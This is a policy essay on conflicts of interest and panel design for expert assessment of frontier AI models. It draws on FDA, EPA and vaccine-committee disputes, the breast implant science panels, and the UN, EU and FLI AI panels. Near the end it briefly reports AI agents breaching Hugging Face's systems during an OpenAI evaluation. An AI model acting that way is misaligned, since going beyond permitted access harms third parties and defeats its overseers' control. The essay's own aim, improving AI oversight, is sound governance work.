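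Averaging experts with opposed biases can greatly reduce error. If two of the four insiders lean 10 points too high and two lean 10 points too low, the biases cancel and the expected squared error falls from 125 to 25. But they cancel fully only if they are equal in size, and nobody can measure them. If one pair leans by 30 points instead of 10, the average is off by 10 points again and the expected squared error is back to 125. Experts who know their answers will be averaged also have a reason to exaggerate.

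Mixing the groups is safer than relying on either. Four insiders and four outsiders with independent errors score 87.5 on a simple average, compared with 112.5 for eight of one kind, because the outsiders dilute the bias and the insiders reduce the noise. Four outsiders briefed by insiders score 81 (last row of the table), assuming the briefing halves their own errors but passes on half of the insiders' bias. All these inputs are invented, and if the briefing passed on the whole bias, the four outsiders would score 156, worse than the insiders themselves. The regulator therefore has good reason to let insiders inform the panel, but also to let someone on the other side challenge what they tell it.

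### Roles for conflicted experts

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, bar anyone with a relevant conflict from their study committees unless the Academies find the conflict unavoidable and promptly disclose it to the public. Strong opinions don't automatically disqualify someone, but the Academies try to balance them across the committee. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes a similar rule from the Association of American Medical Colleges. It bars researchers with financial ties to a trial's sponsor from leading the trial, but this is a "rebuttable presumption" that can be set aside if the benefits of the research outweigh the risks. Under rules like these, whoever wants a conflicted expert has to justify the choice. For Tarn 3, the regulator would have to explain in writing why nobody with a weaker tie could do the job.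 Courts need similar screening when they appoint neutral scientists, as in the American litigation over breast implants.

Recusal removes an expert from one question but keeps him or her available for others. According to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the FDA sent 496 invitations for 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids. Members missed meetings because of recusal 15 times, and the FDA waived a financial conflict once. The law allows a waiver if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's work, or if the need for the member outweighs the conflict. The member who received the waiver owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms, less than 5% of that person's investments outside real estate.

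When the FDA grants a waiver to a committee member with a financial conflict, it must publish the size of the interest and its reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. But in 2019 it withdrew its guidance on how it identifies financial conflicts, and it had not replaced that guidance by March 2026, so outsiders can't check whether it treats similar members alike. Recusal would work less well for frontier AI than for drugs. A cardiologist with shares in one drug company can still judge most other drugs, but there are so few frontier developers that an employee of one has a stake in nearly every question about the others.

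Experts with conflicts can still contribute their knowledge in a non-voting role. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, invites some of them as "invited specialists", who can share what they know but don't draft the text that interprets the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation. FDA committees may include a non-voting industry representative, who is exempt from the conflict rules. In frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues would let people who have recently left a developer work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, but not lead it. In such a role, a former Tarn engineer could explain how the filters work, or check that a test had switched them off, while others judged whether the results were reassuring.

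The subcontractor might do all the real work while the lead auditor merely signs. Brundage and colleagues reply that this could happen under any conflict rule. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings personally, which has improved results in financial auditing. But even a committee seat without a vote can reduce public trust. In April 2025, the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees wherever the law allowed, to reduce the perception of industry influence.

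Divestment removes an expert's financial stake without excluding them from the assessment. Brundage and colleagues say that lead auditors should hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the audit should disclose theirs. They also point out that former employees of private companies find it hard to sell their shares at short notice. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 makes selling easier for its former staff, who will have a public price and ready buyers once any lock-up (a period after a listing when insiders agree not to sell) has expired. A regulator can then reasonably ask a former Anthropic engineer to sell before joining a panel, whereas before the listing it might have had to accept disclosure instead.

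A stock market listing also creates new difficulties. Experts who have seen a listed company's confidential test results may not be able to trade its shares lawfully, so they have to sell before being briefed. Tax can deter them from selling. The US government lets regular executive-branch employees defer capital gains tax when they sell to avoid a conflict, but not special government employees, the category that covers most standing members of FDA committees. An engineer who joined a company early might owe millions of dollars in tax to do a few days of public service, and would probably decline.

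People who have never thought about AI may also own shares in listed companies through index funds in their pensions. Brundage and colleagues would require lead auditors to disclose such indirect holdings, which seems proportionate. But their ban on owning shares covers only the company under audit. The FDA treats shares in a competitor as a conflict, which is the better model for frontier AI because a delay to one developer's release can be worth a lot to the others. Selling shares also doesn't remove an expert's commitment to past claims, since an engineer who sold everything last week may have spent five years telling people that the filters work.

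### Conflict rules as a tool for choosing the answer

Whoever decides what counts as a conflict can remove experts for their likely conclusions and present the removal as an ethics measure. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held EPA grants from serving on its advisory committees. Pruitt said this would make the committees more independent of the agency. The directive did not similarly bar scientists with industry funding. Scientists win EPA grants by competing on the quality of their work, so in the model's terms, the directive gave up expertise to remove a bias that the agency had not shown to exist.

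Several groups sued. In February 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled that the EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for the change, and later struck down the bar. That April a federal appeals court in Washington also ruled against the directive, partly because the EPA had not considered whether it would exclude the best-qualified candidates. In June the agency said it would not appeal the New York decision. By then the bar had shaped the committees for more than two years.

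The Energy Department's climate working group shows how an official can get around a balance rule. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced in their points of view and, in general, to meet in public. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers, all known for doubting mainstream assessments of the danger from climate change, and they wrote a report in private. The EPA cited the report when proposing to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Environmental groups sued, and the department dissolved the working group in September 2025. In January 2026, six months after the report became public, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the department had broken the act. Officials can also give a panel a different name. GAO notes that the FDA now holds "expert panels", which FDA officials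 say the act does not cover.

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is the clearest case of accusations of conflicts of interest being used to replace a whole panel. On 9 June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members. He said the committee would no longer be a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", as California Insider reported. Two days later he named the first replacements. He also removed medical associations from the committee's working groups, on the grounds that they were special interest groups.

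The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge suspended 13 of the appointments (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). Selection had historically taken about two years and included conflict-of-interest forms and an in-depth review of each applicant. The new process took less than four months, even on a generous reading. Kennedy had defended the purge as a cure for bias, but Murphy found that at most six of the 15 members then serving had meaningful experience with vaccines, even assuming that the two newest did. The government argued that the new committee was balanced because its members came from many fields. Murphy answered that a committee of non-experts can't represent the range of views among experts.

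Murphy's remedy also caused problems. He suspended even the four members whose expertise he had not faulted, because he considered the whole appointment process tainted. The government had asked him to suspend only enough members to restore balance. In its *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), it objected that the order left the committee without a quorum. It did not contest the parts of the ruling that suspended the committee's votes and the new childhood vaccine schedule. Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that, at the appeal hearing on 6 October, the chief judge said the order did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees. By then the committee had not met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings.

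An AI regulator would be open to the same abuse. It could exclude everyone who had ever worked for a developer, or everyone who had ever taken money from a safety charity. Either rule would sound principled but would largely decide the assessment's conclusion. The regulator should publish its criteria before it has any candidates' names, apply them equally to ties on both sides, and have individual cases decided by someone other than the official who wants the assessment. The criteria also need to cover everyone who addresses the panel. Several studies in the systematic review suggest that conflicts among FDA committee members declined after Congress tightened the rules in 2007, but the review found no similar decline among public speakers, whom the FDA only encourages to disclose their ties. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*,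 Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) similarly complain that the FDA has paid less attention to the ties of committee members who represent patients and consumers, although some belong to organisations that drug companies help to fund.

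## Appointing a panel of scientists from outside the dispute

A regulator with sound conflict rules still has to find people who meet those rules, persuade them to serve and get a usable answer from them. Two American judges tried this in the 1990s, in lawsuits over silicone breast implants. Thousands of women said that silicone gel from their implants had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue, and the manufacturers denied it. Each judge appointed a panel of experts who had no stake in the dispute and had not taken a side. These panels are the best-documented use of neutral scientists in court. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), written for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, compares the two using interviews with the judges, the scientists and lawyers from both sides.

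### Two judges and two panels

Judge Robert Jones had about 70 of the cases in Oregon, and the manufacturers had asked him to exclude the plaintiffs' scientific witnesses. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, a federal judge must check that scientific testimony is relevant and reliable before a jury hears it. Jones appointed four scientists as "technical advisors" to help him with that check, but not to testify at trial (Jones 1996, *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp*).

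Judge Sam Pointer, in Alabama, was managing the early stages of about 27,000 cases from across the country. He appointed the panel under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, which lets a federal judge appoint expert witnesses whom both sides may question. He planned to record the experts' testimony on video so that any court could play it at trial. In 1994 he had turned down a manufacturer's proposal for such a panel, partly because he thought the science was changing too fast. Two years later the plaintiffs asked for one, fearing that local judges would otherwise throw out their experts court by court, and the manufacturers objected.

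| | Jones's advisers | Pointer's National Science Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Task | Advise on whether testimony was reliable enough to admit | Testify on whether implants cause disease |
| Time | About four months | Three years |
| Output | Four separate reports | One joint report and videotaped testimony |
| Cost | About $76,000 | About $940,000, plus at least $1.16 million for the experts' lawyers |
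| Who paid | The parties | The courts paid about $734,000 and the parties the rest |

### Finding four scientists

Judge Jones asked Richard Jones, a medical school professor who was also his first cousin, to find the advisers. Neither side objected. The professor began with about 75 names, but many soon dropped out. A prominent local rheumatologist (a specialist in joints and connective tissue) had written in the newspaper that implants did not cause connective tissue disease, and most of Oregon's other rheumatologists endorsed the article. This ruled them out as neutral experts, so the professor had to find one in Seattle. No local toxicologist was able or willing to serve, so the judge settled for a biochemist, who joined after the main hearing and had only a few weeks to write his report.

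Pointer handed the search to a separate selection panel of six people: a law professor, a mathematician, a physicist with a law degree and three medical doctors. They sold their own shares in the twenty or so companies involved and paid the tax on the gains. After talking to Pointer and the parties, they chose four fields: epidemiology (the study of disease in populations), immunology, toxicology and rheumatology. They telephoned hundreds of scientists over six months. The National Academy of Sciences supplied a useful list of names, but other professional bodies were little help, and some had already taken a side. When people with different views of the dispute suggested the same name, the selectors gave it great weight. All four scientists they nominated had said no at least once.

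Screening for conflicts took about half of the selectors' time, and they found that a friendly telephone call was not enough to uncover them. One candidate told them there was no conflict, then refused to sign the conflict form and revealed having testified for a manufacturer six months earlier for a five-figure sum. The selectors had adapted the form from one that the National Academy of Sciences used, and it covered money, public statements, friends with implants and close colleagues who worked for a party. A junior academic whose head of department had taken a position on the lawsuits counted as having a possible conflict.

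The selectors also excluded anyone who had done research on breast implants or testified about them. Such people might have to judge their own work, and the selectors thought that appointing someone with a stated position, however well qualified, would look like prejudging the case. Earlier involvement did not always rule someone out. The immunologist Betty Diamond had sat on a committee that reviewed the American College of Rheumatology's statement that implants posed no demonstrable extra risk. The committee had proposed adding that more information could be expected about some less typical diseases. The selectors accepted her because this wait-and-see position did not favour either side.

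As a result, nobody on Pointer's panel had ever studied silicone. The parties sent the four scientists more than 2,000 documents, enough to fill 35 feet of shelf, before Pointer told each side to rank its forty most important articles for each expert. Scientists entering a new field would normally call people who know it, but the panel's rules discouraged this. Members could, for example, ask a study's author to clarify the data but not to interpret them. One member got permission to consult two colleagues, then found that the lawyers had been given the colleagues' names, and became reluctant to ask anyone else.

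Experts with a stake in the dispute had access to the panel despite the exclusion rule. One member discussed the central studies with a scientist she didn't know was a paid consultant to a manufacturer. The consultant recommended a book that favoured the manufacturers' view, and the member proposed the consultant as a speaker at one of the panel's hearings. Selectors who keep specialists off a panel therefore still need to screen those who brief it for conflicts of interest.

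### Questions, reports and cross-examination

Judge Jones held a four-day hearing in August 1996, with a day for each field. The parties' experts presented their views, and the lawyers, the judge and the advisers questioned them. The judge limited the lawyers to questions about the science, which ruled out asking about bias or who had funded the research. He then gave the advisers five written questions, such as whether the data supported each expert's conclusions. All four advisers complained that their task was unclear. They found it particularly hard to separate a scientist's method from the conclusion, as *Daubert* seemed to require.

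Pointer asked his panel whether existing research gave a "reliable and reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that implants cause or worsen disease. He also asked whether other qualified people could legitimately disagree with the panel's answer. An AI regulator should ask its panel the second question too, because a panel of four can agree while their field remains divided.

Three of Jones's advisers found little scientific support for the plaintiffs' experts. The epidemiologist was more favourable and thought the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had mostly used reasoning their field accepts. Jones excluded their testimony anyway, holding that none of the 16 studies they relied on showed a large enough increase in risk to prove causation under Oregon law. He drew on an earlier ruling, under similar California law, that a product must more than double the risk of an injury before a court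 can say that it probably caused a particular person's injury.

An invented example shows where the doubling rule comes from. Suppose that a disease affects one woman in 1,000 without implants and that implants raise the risk by half. Among a million women with implants, 1,500 would have the disease instead of 1,000, so the implants would have caused 500 cases. But the chance that implants caused any particular woman's disease would be only one in three, so she would lose her case. In general, if the product multiplies the risk by *R*, the chance that it caused a given case is (*R* − 1)/*R*, which is more than half only when *R* is greater than two. That threshold may be fair for deciding whether one company owes one person money. A regulator deciding whether to allow a product should care about all 500 cases, so it can use the judges' procedure without requiring evidence that the product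 more than doubles the risk.

Pointer's panel reported in November 1998. Each of its four members wrote a chapter, and all four concluded that there was no reliable scientific basis for saying that implants caused the diseases. One plaintiffs' lawyer raised much the same difficulty as Cranor, objecting that Pointer had told the panel to use its own fields' standards of proof, which are stricter than a civil court's. The panel may have been right about the science, but its wording did not quite answer the question a jury would have to decide.

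The lawyers questioned Pointer's four experts twice. In February 1999 each side had up to three hours with each expert and had to submit the general wording of its questions in advance. In April the experts testified on video for eight consecutive days. Several of them had expected their report to be judged on its merits, and they resented the demands for their notes and messages. One had deliberately overwritten each draft so there would be no earlier version to hand over. Pointer had appointed special counsel to represent them, which cost more than the panel. Lawyers from both sides complained about the expense.

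### The undisclosed $500

The February questioning led the plaintiffs' lawyers to a conflict the selectors had missed. One panel member had asked manufacturers to help pay for a professional conference unrelated to implants. He had told the selectors about $5,000 from one company, but not about $500 from another. The second company had also paid him $750 to attend a half-day meeting. A foreign subsidiary of that company was funding work by a biostatistician who had helped him with his part of the report. Nobody had screened the biostatistician, and the subsidiary was not on the list of companies the court had given the panel member.

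The conflict form told panel members to report any changes to the selection panel, but that panel had disbanded. The plaintiffs asked Pointer to remove the expert, dismiss the rest of the panel and withdraw its report. He refused the day before the April testimony began. He found that the contacts had not affected the expert's work and that most had taken place after the report was public. He had also deliberately left panel members free to deal with drug companies on other matters, so the expert had reasonably believed that the contacts were allowed. He thought a stricter rule would have excluded a large share of the academics best qualified to serve.

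He still let the plaintiffs question the expert about the payments at length. The expert considered the allegations "scurrilous and unfounded" and had threatened to resign if anyone raised them, but eventually answered everything. Pointer wrote that the episode revealed a "cultural chasm" between scientists and lawyers. He observed that scientists judge research by what is on the page and tend to treat questions about a researcher's motives as an attack on that person's integrity, whereas lawyers start from distrust and look for influences that may have affected the researcher, even unconsciously.

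Cochrane's review gives the lawyers some support, since it inferred a bias in manufacturers' studies that standard checks of method miss. But the other three panel members had reached the same conclusion from different kinds of evidence, which is a better reason to trust the report than a judge's view of what one expert was thinking. The failure was mostly administrative, and an AI regulator could avoid it at little expense by screening the assistants, listing subsidiaries and major investors, and naming someone to receive new disclosures until the panel has finished.

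### How well the panels worked

Hooper and colleagues found that both panels' conclusions agreed with those of later independent reviews, including one that the Institute of Medicine published in 1999. This suggests that four outsiders can learn an unfamiliar subject well enough to reach the same conclusions as other scientists. The agreement is weaker evidence that the conclusions were right, because the reviewers read much of the same research and any flaw in it could have misled them all. The comparison also includes only reviews that existed by 2001.

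The lawyers' opinions of the report depended on whether it helped their clients. Defence lawyers found it extremely useful, and most plaintiffs' lawyers thought it was worth very little. Yet almost all the lawyers on both sides said the questioning of Pointer's experts had been fair. By contrast, lawyers from both sides complained that they had had little say in choosing Jones's advisers and knew little about them, and almost all the plaintiffs' lawyers thought they had had too little chance to question the advisers. Pointer spent much of the extra time and money on giving the losing side fewer grounds for complaint.

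The report affected the litigation before any jury saw the videos. Claims for immune and connective tissue disease lost their value in settlement talks, and judges cited the report when they excluded similar testimony. In one case a judge did not let the jury hear the panel's findings, and the jury awarded $10 million. The trial judge later overturned the award for lack of scientific evidence. The videos were still being edited in March 2001, almost two years after the testimony, and by then most of the cases had settled. Most panel members thought firmer deadlines would have let them finish the whole job in a year.

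### Why judges seldom appoint experts

Few judges have followed either example. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) surveyed federal trial judges and found that 86 of the 431 who replied (20%) had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, just over half of them only once. In a 1998 survey reported in *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002), 74% of judges said they did not appoint such experts, and another 16% said they did so only in cases with difficult scientific or technical evidence. Sidak, who had recently served as a court-appointed economic expert, still described the practice as "rarely employed" in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (2013).

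Of the judges who answered the question, 87% thought a court-appointed expert could help in some types of case. When Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, 50 said few cases needed one and 39 mentioned respect for the adversarial system, in which the parties, not the judge, produce the evidence. Fewer mentioned the difficulty of finding someone neutral (14), the problem of paying the expert (14), and noticing the need too late (13). A regulator need not share the judges' reluctance to interfere with the parties' evidence, but it would face all three practical problems.

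Court-appointed experts also have great influence. Of 58 judges who described how a disputed issue was resolved, 51 said the result was consistent with the expert's advice and only two said it was not. The experts did not necessarily cause those results, and 21 of the 51 judges volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only factor, or not the main one. But one judge told the researchers that "to appoint an expert is to decide the case". If that is even partly true, choosing the panel deserves as much care as questioning it. Pointer's use of a separate selection panel is a better model for this than Jones's use of his cousin, regardless of how well the cousin did the job.

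### Members for a frontier AI panel

Most members of a panel assessing a model like Tarn 3 could come from neighbouring fields. Computer security specialists could judge whether a test network resembles a real one and whether the people attacking the filters were skilled enough. Statisticians could check whether 20 runs are enough to support the claim and whether the testers reported all of them. If the worry were that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, biosecurity specialists could say which steps are hard for an amateur and whether the model's advice makes them easier.

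Safety engineers who assess aircraft or nuclear plants would look at how safeguards fail together. Suppose Tarn has two filters and each misses 1% of hacking requests. If the misses are independent, one request in 10,000 gets past both. If both filters miss the same requests because the same trick defeats them, one in 100 does. An engineer with years of experience looking for shared causes of failure would ask about this early on, even without knowing how the filters work.

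These fields have conflicts too. Many toxicologists had worked for the implant manufacturers, and many security specialists work for or sell to the large technology companies that build or finance frontier AI. The security experts who signed the open letter about Fable 5 are in much the same position as Oregon's rheumatologists. The selectors would also have to check whether biosecurity researchers share donors with AI safety groups. Statisticians and safety engineers without strong ties or public positions are probably the easiest to find.

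If the regulator copied Pointer's ban on anyone who had studied the product, it would lose nearly everyone who has tested a frontier model. A narrower rule would exclude people who have taken a position on the question in dispute, such as whether Tarn's filters are good enough, but allow others who have studied such filters. The panel would also need someone who understands how developers train these models. Pointer's panel asked a polymer chemist for help, but the chemist's report arrived after the members had finished theirs and had no apparent influence on it. A machine-learning researcher should therefore be available from the first day, as a member if the selectors can find one without a disqualifying tie, and otherwise as a non-voting adviser.

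Candidates for Pointer's panel were told to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year, or roughly 200 to 300 hours, but the panel took about two years to produce its report. An AI panel might need a similar number of hours, though this is a guess. A statistician could probably be useful within weeks, as the Oregon biochemist was, while a safety engineer might need a few months of part-time study to understand how a model and its filters interact. Paying members to work full-time would shorten the process a lot, since 250 hours is about six weeks of full-time work.

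The government's order in the Fable dispute lasted 18 days, so even six weeks would have been too long. Pointer needed more than three months just to appoint his four members. A panel that a regulator assembles after a dispute begins is therefore a poor way to decide an urgent release. It is better suited to questions that will outlast any one model, such as how well success on a simulated network predicts success against a real company. A standing panel could avoid some of the delay.

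### When there is little to review

Pointer told his panel to review existing research, not to do its own. This was reasonable because the panel had a lot to review, including 24 controlled studies on connective tissue disease alone. A panel on a new AI model might have only the developer's tests from the past few weeks and perhaps one outside evaluation. Research on earlier models would help, but it might not apply to a model with new capabilities.

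A finding of "no reliable scientific basis" means much less with so little evidence. Suppose a danger is real and each study has a 30% chance of detecting it. If 20 independent teams look for it, the chance that they all miss it is less than 0.1%. If only two look, the chance is 49%. A panel could truthfully report "no reliable scientific basis" in both cases, so it should also state how large a danger the existing studies would probably have detected.

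Jasanoff argues in *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation* that appointing experts does not solve the problem of judging evidence, because in most modern disputes the relevant expertise "is not to be had for the asking". The parties must assemble the evidence from incomplete and contradictory sources, and each does so to support its own account of what went wrong. This criticism is stronger for frontier AI than for implants, because the developer controls the model and often produces most of the data. A neutral panel that reads only what Tarn has chosen to measure will be limited by those choices, even if every member is honest and Tarn reports every result accurately.

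The panel therefore needs the power to order new tests. For Tarn 3, it could have a team outside the company repeat the 20 break-in runs, or add an attack that Tarn's testers had not tried. To do this, it would need technical staff, computing power and access to the model with its safeguards off, none of which Pointer's panel had to ask for. Its members would also have to choose tests while still learning the subject, so they would probably rely most on specialists early on, when they were least able to tell good advice from bad.

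## Standing expert panels on AI

A standing panel doesn't have to spend months finding members when a dispute begins. Four bodies of outside experts now assess AI risk. The United Nations has a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the officials who enforce it. The International AI Safety Report surveys the science for the governments that attended a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. A group of reviewers grades developers for the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaigning nonprofit, publishes twice a year.

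| | Who chooses the members | What they work from | Legal effect of a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Existing research | None |
| EU panel | The European Commission | Available evidence, plus information the Commission may demand from developers | Can prompt an official investigation |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and international bodies nominate its advisory panel | Existing research | None |
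| AI Safety Index | FLI | Public documents and a voluntary company survey | None |

### Seats and interests

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that founded the UN panel, the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve. More than 2,600 people applied. Desmarais (2026) reported that the Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, according to the Inquirer. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* reports that Ukraine, which abstained,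 raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

The American vote could make the panel's findings less widely accepted, since most of the leading developers are American. The limit on seats per nationality also excludes some expertise. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers but only two of the panel's 40 seats. The limit is reasonable in exchange for the support of 117 governments, but it means the panel isn't the group that knows most about frontier AI.

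Candidates for the UN panel must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures current. But the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures, doesn't specify who should review them, and doesn't bar ties to developers. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind, and Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta. Other members work for Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, and one founded Alibaba Cloud.

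The EU's AI Act is stricter. It requires the Commission to choose experts who are independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models, which would exclude Barral and Nickel. The independence test doesn't mention campaign groups or their donors, so someone whose charity depends on AI being dangerous could pass it, but members must also declare their interests publicly, which should reveal the tie.

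Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one person to an advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed and collectively had full discretion over the content. This protects the text from government editing, but it also lets the contributors decide how much of their own disagreement to show. The chair, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also helps run LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit. That role is a prior commitment under the definitions used here, though it doesn't make him wrong.

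### The July criticism of the UN panel

The UN panel first met in March 2026 and published its first findings four months later, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that developers largely design the safety tests of their own systems. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance depends largely on "developer goodwill".

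On 8 July, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden accused the panel of relying on the kind of evidence it had warned against. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) cites the panel's benchmark scores and its estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The panel's references only partly support the charge. The benchmark scores come from Epoch AI and from Scale AI, a company that sells training data to developers. The doubling time comes from METR, a third-party assessor. None of these is a frontier developer, but Tucker and colleagues also object to "developer-adjacent" evidence. That term fairly describes Scale AI's scores and, to some extent, METR's estimate, since METR needs developers' cooperation to test models before release.

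More seriously, the panel doesn't explain how it accounted for these ties. It could label each important figure with who ran the test, who paid for it and who provided access to the model.

The critics also said that the report "presents a smoothed broad consensus", although the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well. The report describes some disputes among researchers. For example, one study found that employment of young American workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The report also lists seven subjects on which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions. But it gives no comparable account of disputes among the panel's own members, and states only that they broadly agree and that none of them is expected to endorse every point. A reader can't tell whether one member or fifteen doubted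 the passage on losing control of AI agents. The UN panel could report how many members dissented from each main finding and say whether qualified people could legitimately disagree with it, as Judge Pointer asked his experts to do.

The complaint that the report gives too much space to frontier AI and catastrophe is weaker, because five of the report's eight headline findings are about matters such as unequal access, the conditions that make AI useful, and human rights. Several of the critics study AI's social and legal effects, so they too have a prior commitment about which topics should come first.

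The UN panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations of its members' interests. They write that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) also covers the professional staff who support its authors, whereas the UN resolution's disclosure rule covers only candidates and members. People who assist the UN panel could therefore go unscreened, like the biostatistician in the breast implant case.

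The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* traces the missing rules to the negotiations that created the panel. Governments couldn't agree on detailed procedures, so they adopted a vague resolution. At the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of all member states decides such rules.

One of the critics' questions was whether governments filter the panel's findings, as they do when they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, which predates the criticism, the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The FAQ also cites the disclosure rule as a safeguard of impartiality, but outsiders can't check the disclosures because they can't see them. In late September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts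 after the British outlet Byline Times investigated the panel's links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

Four days before that story, the panel had published its first brief on a single incident. In that incident, AI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation at OpenAI that summer. Barral and Nickel work for OpenAI's competitors, and another member works for Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. The FDA treats shares in a competitor as a conflict, and a salary from one is a stronger tie. These members may have had no influence on the brief, or only proper influence, but the resolution contains no recusal rule that would let the panel show this. Tucker and colleagues had asked for such a rule in July.

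### What an EU alert can set off

The EU panel is the only one of the four that can start a legal process. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it may send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for "systemic risk", a legal category that brings extra duties. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

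The Commission may then demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to do the testing. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Developers that refuse to comply face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

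An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to do any of this. It is more like a request for a search warrant than a verdict, so experts can reasonably issue one on much weaker evidence than a ban would need. Under the decision rule for Tarn 3, if overlooking a dangerous model were 99 times as bad as investigating a safe one, an alert would be worthwhile whenever the chance of danger was above 1%. A recall would need a much higher probability, because a mistaken recall does much more harm than a mistaken investigation.

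If the panel can show why it needs a developer's unpublished information, the Commission may also order the developer to provide it. The act leaves the panel's detailed procedures to a separate Commission regulation. The panel has the strongest powers of the four bodies, but its record of using them is the shortest because the articles on alerts and investigations have applied only since 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the panel has issued an alert.

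### Grades from a campaigning organisation

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains. In the summer edition, seven reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute chose the reviewers, the indicators and the companies, and its staff compiled the evidence.

FLI also campaigns on the subject it grades. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Since its winter edition (*AI Safety Index*, 2025), the Index has scored companies on whether they endorsed that statement. In the release for the summer edition, FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges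 even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

The statement probably has little effect on the grades. It is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, or about 0.07 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. That could reverse the order of Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87), but not of Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28). But reviewers choose their own weights, and some may give the statement much more weight than other reviewers do.

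FLI selected its reviewers for expertise and the absence of conflicts of interest. Most are academics, and some lead nonprofits. This largely removes the most obvious conflict, since a professor doesn't lose salary or shares when a developer gets an F. But it doesn't address prior commitments. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. On the Index's web page, Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". He may be right, but a developer with a bad grade will notice that none of the reviewers' biographies suggests someone known for thinking the dangers are exaggerated.

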